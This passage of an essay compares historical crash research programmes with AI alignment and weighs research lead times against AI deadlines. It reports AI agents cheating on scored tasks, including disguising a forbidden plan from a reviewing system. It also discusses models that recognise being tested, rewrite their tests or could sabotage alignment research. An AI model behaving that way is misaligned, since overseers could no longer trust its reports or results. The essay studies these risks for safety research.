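They also had nearly unlimited money and the support of American industry. If they had had money for only one method in 1942, they would have had to make the choice Conant warned against. The US government was also their only customer. It paid for the bombs, decided when they were good enough and used them, so nobody had to persuade separate companies to adopt the result.

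Finally, they had a clear test of success, but they could not set off a small atomic explosion as an experiment because, as Smyth pointed out, too little material does not explode at all. Nobody fully tested the uranium bomb before Hiroshima. But physicists could measure specks of plutonium, and gunners could fire the gun without a nuclear charge. More than a year before they needed a bomb, they learned that the plutonium gun would fail. A tiny sample was enough to show this because it behaved in the same way as the material that would go into the weapon.

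## Crash programmes begun before the science was ready

The bomb's designers learned from a tiny sample of plutonium that one of their plans would fail, because they already had a good theory of how plutonium behaves. American officials later ran two large programmes that each had a clear goal but no theory as good: one to find a cancer virus and a vaccine against it, and the other to build machines that could see, reason and understand speech. Both missed their main goal but produced research that others found very useful. OpenAI has since tried a small crash programme for alignment, and several writers have proposed bigger ones.

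### The hunt for a human cancer virus

In 1911 Peyton Rous gave chickens tumours by injecting them with cell-free tumour extracts, and concluded that a virus was responsible. Few cancer researchers took much interest until 1953, when others confirmed that Ludwik Gross had transmitted leukaemia between mice in a similar way. If viruses also caused human cancers, a vaccine might prevent them, as one soon did for polio. According to Carl Baker's *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*, excitement about the mouse results spread to Congress, which gave the National Cancer Institute (NCI) an extra $1 million for this work in 1958. The NCI set up a Special Virus Leukemia Program in 1964 and later widened it into the Special Virus Cancer Program. According to MIT News, the NCI spent more than $6.5 billion (in 2017 dollars) on cancer viruses over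 15 years, more than the Human Genome Project received.

The managers took their methods from the Defense Department and NASA, as the historian Robin Scheffler explains in an interview on the Cancer History Project website. NCI staff set the goals, listed the scientific problems and the materials needed, and paid for pieces of the plan through contracts. Before that, the institute had mostly given grants to scientists who proposed their own projects. The new plan depended on there being a human cancer virus to find.

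In December 1971 President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which began what people called the war on cancer. Abir-Am (2020), reviewing Scheffler's history, puts the new funding at about $100 million and describes the search for cancer viruses as central to the policy. Nixon expected to win within a few years. Pierotti (2017), in *The molecular understanding of cancer*, thinks this was far too optimistic, because researchers still knew little about the disease and disagreed about whether viruses or other exposures caused it.

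By 1973 so many scientists were complaining about the virus programme that the NCI's advisory board asked a committee of nine, under Norton Zinder, to review it. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* summarised the committee's findings in March 1974. In one year the programme had spent $42 million on 131 contracts, about $320,000 each. The National Institutes of Health, the NCI's parent body, had spent $120 million on 2,000 virology grants, about $60,000 each. Until the previous June, contractors had often sat on the committee that reviewed their own contracts. Contracts were renewed almost automatically, and Zinder's committee thought this partly explained why some of the research was poor. It concluded that the programme had become "an end in itself, its existence justifying its further existence". It wanted the NCI to end every contract within three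 years and let anybody compete for the money.

Yet Zinder's committee called the scientific case for studying viruses in human cancer well founded and thought viruses probably caused some human cancers. Better management would therefore have made the search fairer and probably improved the research, but researchers would still have been looking for human cancer viruses.

Other critics objected to the cancer programme as a whole. The Cancer Letter reported that the Nobel laureates Arthur Kornberg and Salvador Luria charged on national television in 1974 that the programme was taking money from basic research. Members of the National Cancer Institute's own advisory board partly agreed. Bush and the Bowman committee had feared this crowding out, although according to a report kept by the institute, others complained just as vehemently that too much money was going to basic research.

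### What the virus hunters found instead

Scientists eventually found viruses that cause a minority of cancers, but no single virus that causes cancer in general. Damania (2016), in *A Virological Perspective on Cancer*, lists seven human tumour viruses and attributes 20–25% of the world's cancer burden to infections of all kinds, while MIT puts the share at nearly one case in six. One of the seven is human papillomavirus (HPV). *Viral oncogenesis in cancer* dates the proposal that HPV causes cervical cancer to 1976, and the identification of two high-risk types in tumours to 1983. The vaccine that followed in 2006 was the kind of product the planners had wanted, but it arrived 35 years after the Act and prevents only a few kinds of cancer.

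The most valuable results came from research on retroviruses, such as Rous's chicken virus, which copy their genes into the DNA of the cells they infect. In 1976 a group that included Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus traced the gene that lets Rous's virus cause tumours to a normal gene in chicken cells. Researchers then found many more such genes, and came to understand cancer as a disease of a cell's own genes, which can be disturbed by viruses, smoke or copying errors. The search for cancer viruses had therefore helped to show that most cancers aren't caused by infection.

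In 1980 researchers found the first human retrovirus, HTLV-1, which causes a rare leukaemia. So when doctors began to see AIDS cases the following year, virologists already knew how to look for a human retrovirus, and the cause turned out to be another retrovirus, HIV. Baker quotes the NCI geneticist Stephen O'Brien, who credits the virus programme's funding with enabling scientists to recognise that AIDS was viral.

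Baker worked at the NCI and wanted to defend it, and nobody can tell how much of this the 2,000 grant-holders would have discovered anyway. His evidence is better on the programme's supply of research materials. In the early years many laboratories were working with contaminated or mislabelled cells. The programme paid for reliable cell lines, virus samples, antibodies and test animals, which individual scientists had little reason to produce for everybody else. Zinder's committee wanted to keep this service, but thought its quality control could be better and that good scientists outside the programme should be able to use it.

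Contractors could also drop a family of viruses after a clear negative result, but there was always another to try. *Steve Oroszlan*, a memoir of one of the programme's scientists, describes a group that surveyed cancer patients for signs of adenoviruses, which cause tumours in hamsters. The survey was negative, so the group moved on to retroviruses.

### Strategic Computing and the robot that lost the road

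DARPA began its Strategic Computing programme in 1983. Roland and Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002) estimates that the agency spent an extra $1 billion on it over ten years. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to improve chips, computers and AI software together until they produced a broad base of machine intelligence. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, doubted that Congress would pay for that, so he insisted on three products: a driverless reconnaissance vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help the Navy plan battles. The published plan had timelines for all three, running to 1993.

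The planners worked backwards from the products. They calculated that to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, the vehicle would need an expert system (a program that applies rules written by people) that could apply about 7,000 rules a second. Existing ones managed 50 to 100. Its vision would need 10 to 100 billion computer instructions a second, at least 250 times what existing machines could do. Nobody knew whether a computer that fast, with that many rules, would be able to see, though the numbers made the problem look like engineering. The planners had admitted in an earlier draft that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", and Roland and Shiman point out that nobody can schedule a breakthrough.

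In May 1985 the vehicle, a fibreglass box on eight wheels built by the defence company Martin Marietta, followed about a kilometre of paved road in just under 18 minutes. This was slower than walking, but DARPA claimed it was 100 times faster than any previous autonomous vehicle. The engineers then found out how hard machine vision was. Dirt on the tarmac, shadows, road repairs and low autumn sun on polished pebbles all interfered with the vehicle's vision system. One road-following program worked only on flat ground, and its replacement couldn't handle curves.

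DARPA had meant the vehicle to be a testbed for university researchers as well as an exhibit. But Martin Marietta faced frequent public demonstrations and could not risk an embarrassing failure, so it chose cautious methods that would get it through the next demonstration. A subcontractor's program for avoiding obstacles was so specialised that it didn't work in a car park. The university teams could rarely test their own, riskier ideas on the vehicle, so Carnegie Mellon converted its own van, which in early tests moved at ten centimetres a second. DARPA eventually cancelled the Army vehicle, but the university was still running vans of this kind when Roland and Shiman finished their book.

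Strategic Computing's work on speech recognition and natural language met or exceeded its goals, and the Navy got two useful planning systems. Supporters say that DART, a program for planning military transport, repaid all of Strategic Computing's AI spending through its use in the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA also helped companies build computers with many processors working at once. But the programme did not produce machine intelligence, and in the early 1990s DARPA redirected the effort to high-performance computing without much public explanation or any request for one from Congress.

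Gwern suggests in *ARPA and SCI* that many of the goals were premature. That seems right, but some of the money also went to the wrong approach. Expert systems, one of the main investments, became one of the main disappointments. Roland and Shiman mention that the "new connectionism", an approach modelled on the connections between brain cells, influenced the programme in the late 1980s but lost prominence before the programme ended. Today's AI systems are neural networks, which descend from research of that kind. But they needed far more data and computing power than anyone had then, so switching to connectionism early would probably not have produced machine intelligence by 1993 either.

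### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Jan Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. The team didn't claim to have the science it needed, but hoped to find it by building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, checking that the system was trustworthy, and then running it on a very large scale.

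In its best-known experiment, published that December, the team studied how people could supervise AI more capable than themselves. It used a model about as capable as GPT-2 as a stand-in for the human supervisor and trained the much stronger GPT-4 on the weak model's answers, including its mistakes. With a method that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own answers when they differed from the weak model's, it performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was better than the weak model, but not as good as GPT-4 could have done if trained on correct answers. The weak model's mistakes may not resemble those of a person judging a superintelligence, but within six months of starting, the team had turned a vague worry into something that others could measure.

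In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that the company had put products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic to continue similar work, and Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence. No single team has taken over the original mission, but parts of it continue in several places, including Resolution, whose founders are also betting on automated research.

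The team lasted about ten months of its planned 48, so its history is weak evidence on whether a deadline can produce alignment science. It does show that a mission inside a company can lose its leaders and computing power long before anyone knows whether the research would have worked.

### Proposals for a bigger effort

A government could make a more durable commitment, as Samuel Hammond proposed in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Under his proposal, the US government would compel the leading AI companies to share their plans in confidence and work together on safety. It would build secure data centres, some with no connection to outside networks, and require companies to do their riskiest training there. Outside scientists would get access to large models, and the government would train models for its own use.

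Hammond proposed to address the missing science by building dangerous models early and studying them. He wanted the government to fund models well beyond what companies could then afford, as well as research that deliberately trains AI systems to behave badly. He argued that if alignment is as hard as the pessimists think, either everyone will die anyway or the project will produce solid grounds for shutting everything down.

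In 2023, Hammond compared the Manhattan Project's cost, $24 billion by his figure, with the at most $200 million spent to train GPT-4, and thought several billion dollars would buy a look at the future of AI. Anthropic alone now has $131 billion on hand, so a government would have to spend far more to get ahead of the companies. Hammond also accepted some risk that his project would create a superintelligence, because he preferred to find out under controlled conditions. It is harder to be confident in those controls now that Claude models have attacked real computer systems during exercises.

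In *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, Chris van Merwijk (2022) considered a scenario in which leading AI scientists take the danger seriously only a few months or years before AGI, and a government then gives dozens of them tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. He asked what they would wish somebody had done beforehand. He thought such a project would have failed in 2022. Too few top scientists would have joined, because they didn't share an understanding of the problem. Those who did join would have had no adequate roadmap, and he doubted that even 40 of the best could work one out in a few years, since conceptual progress is hard to divide among many people.

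He therefore wanted two kinds of research done in advance. Some should clarify the danger and how it would arise, so that the future team agrees on what it is trying to prevent. The rest should narrow down the ways of building aligned AGI until a large team could develop one of them quickly. Researchers have made more progress on the first kind. By 2025, for example, Anthropic could measure how much worse a model behaved when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. There is still no roadmap for building aligned AGI, and even a detailed attempt such as UK AISI's debate sketch has large gaps.

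One commenter explained that the atomic bomb's builders were much further along than alignment researchers are. The builders had two main unknowns, how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and how fast they could separate it. Once they knew both, they could divide the first by the second to estimate when a bomb would be ready. Nobody knows which quantities would give a similar estimate for alignment. The commenter's account leaves out a good deal, but van Merwijk agreed that bomb theory in 1942 was far ahead of alignment theory.

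### Would Apollo be a better model?

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) respond to an American commission that recommended a Manhattan-style race to build AGI. They propose a programme modelled on Apollo instead. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of national income a year, or $100 billion today, but Apollo was civilian and public. Chessen and Martell think a secret military project would make people distrust AI and push China into a more dangerous race. Their programme would spread AI through schools, hospitals and small businesses, pay for technical approaches that companies neglect, and invest heavily in safety research.

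They are persuasive about secrecy, which also kept outsiders from questioning the bomb project. But safety is one of several aims in the AGI programme they describe, and these may conflict. If alignment is still unsolved, spreading AGI through society as fast as possible could make things worse.

Apollo is also a poor model for programmes that lack the science they need. Roland and Shiman argue that planners can manage a system as complicated as the Apollo spacecraft when all its components exist or are within reach. Strategic Computing's components still had to be invented. The cancer planners had also borrowed methods from NASA, but couldn't use them to determine whether there was a virus to find.

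### How alignment compares with the bomb

A government that wanted a crash programme today could supply some of what the bomb's builders had, but not all of it:

| What the bomb's builders had | Alignment in late 2026 | Could a government supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the problem, and good reason to think they could solve it | Missing | No, though it could pay people to look for it |
| Several methods that could fail separately | Partly there, but many depend on findings from present models carrying over to stronger ones | Partly |
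| Plentiful money and industrial help | Available, mostly inside frontier labs | Yes |
| One customer | Several competing companies | Yes, by law |
| Leaders who could see the whole effort and move people | Missing across companies | Yes, but outsiders might see less |
| A clear test of success | Missing, because a misaligned model can pass its tests | No |
| Small samples that behaved like the finished product | Disputed | No |

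The most important parallel with Los Alamos may be its reliance on small samples of plutonium. A small AI model may lack the very ability that makes a large one dangerous, such as recognising when somebody is testing it. If findings from present models carry over to larger ones, researchers can discover their mistakes early and with little wasted work, as Los Alamos did with the plutonium gun. If they don't, funding more methods helps less than it seems to, because many of them would fail together.

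The narrower goal of stopping a slightly superhuman system from sabotaging AI research would do better on several rows. Researchers broadly agree on what sabotage is, and they can plant examples of it in today's models. They still couldn't be sure of catching sabotage that is better hidden than the planted examples.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, tries to design a government project around uncertainty about how hard alignment is. Its leaders would keep gathering evidence on that question, decide in advance which risks would halt development, and stay willing to give up the race. Each approach to alignment would have its own team, and teams could merge if one direction looked especially promising. On the Manhattan Project, Groves had little need for rules about giving up, because his scientists had good reason to think a bomb was possible.

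### Can a mission create the science it lacks?

Someone who wants a crash programme now could argue that choosing to wait for the science often means slower progress. Los Alamos worked out the physics of implosion in about a year because it had to. The virus programme was useful even though its main hypothesis was mostly wrong, because it brought people into a neglected field and paid for supplies that everybody needed. An alignment mission could do the same by giving outside researchers large models, computing power and a shared collection of models with known faults. These would help both theorists and experimenters, whoever turns out to be right about the problem.

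Its opponents could reply that a large programme makes a wrong idea harder to abandon. Contracts, committees and careers come to depend on the idea, and the programme often pays the people best placed to notice the mistake. Martin Marietta's engineers reasonably wrote software for the next demonstration, because DARPA would judge them on it. If an alignment programme had to show falling rates of misbehaviour every six months, the rates could easily fall because models had become better at recognising tests. The programme would also compete for a small number of researchers, and might draw away the few working on an unfashionable theory.

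Los Alamos is weaker support for a mission than it first appears. Its scientists lacked the physics of implosion, but they knew how the metal should behave and could see in photographs when it didn't. The cancer planners had no comparable way to tell whether they were getting closer. Alignment researchers are in the position of Los Alamos when they study a fault they can reproduce, such as a model that rewrites its tests, but closer to that of the cancer planners when they worry about a superintelligence that hides its aims.

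The by-products also have to arrive in time to be useful. HIV research benefited from the virus programme a decade after the National Cancer Act, and the HPV vaccine was useful in 2006 because people were still getting cervical cancer. A discovery about neural networks that proves useful ten years from now will help with alignment only if nobody has built an uncontrollable AI before then.

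## Research lead times, deadlines and automated research

Studies of how long research takes to become useful give averages from about four years to about thirty, mainly because they use different start and end points. A ten-year delay would therefore not be unusually long. Such delays matter to alignment researchers because they may not have that much time, unless someone slows AI development or AI speeds up the research.

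### From a finding to its first use

For *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), the economist Edwin Mansfield asked research executives at 76 large American manufacturers about the products and processes their companies had introduced between 1975 and 1985. The executives said that about 11% of the products and 9% of the processes would have come at least a year later without recent academic research. For these innovations, the average time from the last academic finding the company needed to the first commercial introduction was about seven years. Mansfield excluded research more than 15 years old, which must have lowered the average, although an earlier study with no such limit also got about seven. Bigger companies were slower, by almost four years for every extra $10 billion in annual sales. The delay was significantly shorter for innovations from 1986 to 1994, according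 to AcaWiki's summary of his later survey, *Academic research and industrial innovation*.

Adams (1990), in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, found that research took roughly 20 years after appearing in the academic community to raise an industry's productivity. The lag was about ten years for academic technology and about 30 for science that reached an industry through other industries.

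These results don't contradict each other, because a first sale can come long before a product is common enough to change an industry. Adams's measure may be more relevant to alignment. By Mansfield's measure, the delay ends when one frontier lab adopts a new safety method, but the labs that haven't adopted it can still build something dangerous.

Delays measured by patent citations are shorter. Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) reports on 6,671 projects that the European Research Council funded between 2007 and 2016. It measures the time from a paper's publication to its citation in a patent application. The average is low partly because inventors usually apply for a patent well before there is a product. It also excludes citations that hadn't happened yet, so a 2014 paper first cited in 2030 would raise the average.

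*The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) found that machine learning papers on subjects such as fairness and privacy took more than eight years on average to reach a patent, but far less time to reach public code repositories. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) found that many scientists were using foundation models (large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks) that were three to six years old. The delay between a finding and its use can be much shorter inside a frontier lab. Anthropic restarted a training run within days of noticing that its practice tasks were faulty, but it was repairing a known kind of fault, and a new theorem about debate needs much more work before a lab can use it.

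These figures all leave out the time it took to produce the finding. If a researcher spends five years getting a result and then waits Mansfield's seven years for it to be used, the full lead time is 12 years. Mansfield's survey and the patent studies also cover only research that somebody eventually used.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Call the deadline the moment after which a result comes too late to help, for instance because somebody has built an AI that people can no longer control. A simple rule then combines the lead time with the usual considerations:

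expected value = chance of success × payoff × chance that the deadline falls after the lead time

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance that the deadline has arrived rises evenly from zero at the start to 30% after two years, then evenly to 50% after five years. The chance after one year is therefore 15%.

A funder has to choose between two projects that cost the same. The basic project has a 10% chance of success, a payoff of 100 and a lead time of five years, so it is worth 0.10 × 100 × 0.50 = 5.0. The applied project has a 60% chance of success, a payoff of 8 and a lead time of one year, so it is worth 0.60 × 8 × 0.85 = 4.1. The basic project wins, but not by much, and small changes make a large difference:

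| Change to the example | Basic project | Applied project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| The deadline comes two years later | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| The basic project takes half as long | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| The basic project has a 5% chance of success | 2.5 | 4.1 |

If the deadline comes two years later, the five-year basic project has a 37% chance of being too late, which is the chance that the original deadline would have fallen within three years. Halving the project's lead time to two and a half years instead helps slightly more, lowering the chance of being too late to 33%.

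The last row is the most troublesome because the choice depends on a difference in probability that nobody can measure. The two projects are equally good when the basic one has about an 8% chance of success, so someone who estimates 10% should fund the basic project and someone who estimates 5% should fund the applied one. Even a record of 20 finished projects of the same kind would hardly help, because you would expect two successes at 10% and one at 5%, and luck could easily produce either. Alignment has no such record. Christiano's figure of about 10% for ARC's most ambitious goals is an informed guess, and a well-informed critic could reasonably halve it.

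The payoffs are no easier to estimate. The applied project is the better choice if there is more than about a 59% chance that the deadline falls within five years, but forecasters disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive.

The calculation is still useful against the common argument that slow research is pointless because there may be only two years left. In the example, the five-year project comes out ahead even with a 30% chance of a two-year deadline. The argument holds only for people who are nearly certain that the deadline is short.

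### Results along the way

The rule assumes that a project produces either its full result or nothing, but most research produces partial results before it finishes. Suppose the basic project also has a 30% chance of producing a partial result after two years, with a value of 6. A theorist trying to prove that honest debaters win might, for example, find a quick way to spot arguments for which the proof will never work. There is a 70% chance that a result after two years would come before the deadline, so the partial result adds 0.30 × 6 × 0.70, or about 1.3, which is almost exactly what the project would gain from a two-year postponement.

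A researcher can often get this benefit by changing the order of the work. If two routes to the same theory look equally promising, the one that produces a usable test in the second year is better than the one that produces all its results in the fifth. But a project that must keep producing useful intermediate results may turn into a series of small applied projects, much as Martin Marietta's engineers ended up writing software for the next demonstration.

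Learning early that a project will fail is also valuable. The basic project fails 90% of the time. If a check after one year caught two-thirds of those failures, the funder could stop 60% of these projects then. The average project would run for 2.6 years instead of five, and the same budget would pay for nearly twice as many. Christiano thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out early if its approach will fail, which makes the expected cost of his bet considerably lower than its low chance of success suggests.

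### What an extra year or two would do

Funders can choose which projects to start but have little control over the deadline. AI companies and governments have more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for a slower rate of improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his belief that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided people used the time to advance alignment.

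In the invented example, one extra year raises the basic project from 5.0 to 5.7, and a second raises it to 6.3. The applied project reaches 4.8 after the first extra year and gains nothing more, because it is then certain to finish in time. A slowdown therefore helps slow projects more, and can change which project is better. If the deadline has a 40% chance of falling within two years and a 65% chance of falling within five, the applied project leads by 3.8 to 3.5, but after a two-year postponement the basic project leads by 5.2 to 4.8.

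Amodei seems to want the extra time mostly for work close to present models. He calls them an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well, and he lists better-run laboratories, alignment, interpretability and more testing among the things a slower pace would allow. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* attributes to him the underlying view that well-run operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. The post accepts that there is important truth in this and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but it describes Anthropic's standards as far too low for what is coming. If Amodei is right, a lab should spend an extra year on audits and better training tasks, but if alignment still lacks basic concepts, as Soares thought, more of the year should go to long projects.

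Those projects also have to be under way. A two-year delay helps a theorist who started one last year, or who can count on the delay when deciding what to start. It helps much less if the theorist spends the two years on quick projects and learns of the delay only afterwards.

A slowdown also doesn't automatically lead to safety research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company put security restrictions on Astra, its most advanced model, in August. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59%, but increased use by other models made up about 85% of the fall. Getting people to use the time for alignment, as Amodei's condition requires, may therefore be harder than slowing down.

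The delays that companies have accepted so far are much shorter than a year. In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which Anthropic postponed its next training run by at least six weeks. It also promised that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future AI more capable. Amodei called this waiting period an experiment and a small first step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Even if every lab did the same and each wait delayed the deadline by its full length, the basic project in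 the example would rise only from 5.0 to less than 5.2.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a plan by six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. In the example, a delay of five years or more would make the deadline irrelevant. The basic project would then be worth 10 and the applied one 4.8, based only on their chances of success and payoffs.

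Another way to get more research done before the deadline is to have AI do it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow" and presents automated ones as a major source of hope, but notes that they would also need enough time.

### Ten faults that agents could measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the most encouraging experiment so far, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents a score to improve. They chose ten known faults, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Kirchner works at Anthropic, Chen was in its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

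For each fault, five agents worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. Another AI system checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying the answers of a stronger model. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents could read each other's results before trying again, and they continued for up to 48 hours.

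The score was the fraction of the gap between the original model and a perfect one that training closed. A model that told the truth 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks but made no progress on a third scored zero overall. This made it hard to win by exploiting the quirks of one test. When Chen and colleagues let agents work on a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

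With the full set of benchmarks, the agents' top method for each of the ten faults also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests nearly always reduced the fault in simulated conversations too, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

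The comparison wasn't fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The result is probably better evidence of the value of fast feedback than of who has better ideas. More surprisingly, 30 agent runs that started from a human proposal did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

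Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In a few, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing system. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the agents weren't trying hard to hide the cheating.

In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten faults in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It could only create training data, not invent new methods. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Since the audit measured only these ten faults, the result doesn't show that 60 hours of automated work can replace most of that training. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the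 improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, during which Anthropic's own models developed some of their worst behaviors.

Most of what the agents did belongs in Edison's quadrant. They looked for training that worked, usually by varying a method from the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Nobody asked them to explain why models become sycophantic, and they could raise the score without an explanation.

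### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried the opposite kind of task. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, an agent got six days, $3,000 to run the AI model, further credits for experiments, and internet access. It could not look up the answer because the papers were unpublished. The human researchers then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

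The agents did all the engineering without help, and the directions they proposed were close to those the human authors had taken. But the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of two and one out of six. The agents dismissed promising hypotheses after testing them on tiny hand-picked or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

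The agents were also warned that something was wrong. They had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, whereas Bardeen and Brattain spent months finding out why their amplifier didn't work.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents, and saw nearly all the same failures.

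The agents in both experiments ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the underlying model can't explain why one group did so well and the other so badly. Part of the explanation must be the standard of comparison, since an idea that somebody had eight hours to write is much easier to beat than a paper that took months. The other likely reason is that the agents working on sycophancy got a score, so an agent with a bad idea found out within an hour or so and could try something else. An agent with a badly designed study got only criticism, which it had to interpret.

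OpenAI's account of its own laboratory supports the same conclusion. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. But agent time doesn't measure results. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. People still decided what to work on and which results to pursue. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and it expects research as a whole to speed up less than the figures for code and experiments might suggest. It wants an automated AI researcher, not just an intern, by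 March 2028.

### Which research would speed up first

Research with a clear score will probably speed up first, because an agent can try hundreds of ideas and keep the best without a person judging each one. In alignment, most of this work is in Edison's quadrant. A use-inspired basic researcher has to decide which failures are worth explaining and recognise a good explanation. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were worst at this kind of judgement.

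Even applied work may slow down. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to show up only when a model works on its own for days. An agent can make dozens of half-hour attempts in a weekend, but it can't finish even one if each test takes three days. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

The opposite argument is that theory will benefit most, because programs such as Lean can check every step of a mathematical proof, which makes success as clear as on any benchmark. AlphaEvolve, one of the systems Kirgis and colleagues list, searches for better algorithms by testing each candidate automatically, and its developers reported improvements on mathematical problems. Theorists also don't have to wait for training runs or recruit human judges. If AI could settle a conjecture about debate in a week instead of a year, lead times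 might fall more for theory than for experiments.

This seems right for theorems that someone has already stated. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but it can't check whether those definitions describe a real neural network. Automated mathematics could help a great deal with UK AISI's problems in complexity theory, where much of the work of stating the question is done. It would help agent foundations less, because researchers there are still looking for the right definitions. Human theorists might therefore do best to spend more time stating problems precisely, so that automated systems can work on them once they are good enough.

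How well interpretability suits automation may depend on the kind of explanation sought. ARC's explanations have to yield predictions that can be right or wrong, so an automated search for them would at least have a clear criterion for success, which a search for explanations that people find illuminating would lack.

Automation brings a new danger in research that has no good score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. The plan could fail because the AI sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a solution. They focus on a third possibility, that an honest AI produces convincing research with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then trust the next model when they shouldn't. Much alignment research is vulnerable to this because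 it depends on judgements that are hard to check, such as whether the evidence for a model's safety is strong enough. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment made bad errors of judgement, but experts who had spent months on the same question could see them. A more capable agent may make subtler errors on questions that no expert has studied.

The danger is a reason to work out early how people will check what automated researchers produce, which is a problem in scalable oversight. Irving and Pfau have since bet on automated research at Resolution, so they evidently don't regard the danger as a reason to give up.

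Finally, AI that speeds up alignment research will also speed up AI development, so automation improves the case for slow theory only if it speeds up the theory more than everything else. In the invented example, halving the basic project's lead time raised its value from 5.0 to 6.7 only because the deadline didn't move. If automation also halves the time to the deadline, the project is no more likely to finish first than it was originally, and its value returns to 5.0. If the time to the deadline halves but the basic project still takes five years, its value falls below 5.0. For example, if the original deadline had a 70% chance of falling within ten years, the basic project would now be worth 3.0, while an applied project that had also become twice as fast would still be worth 4.1.
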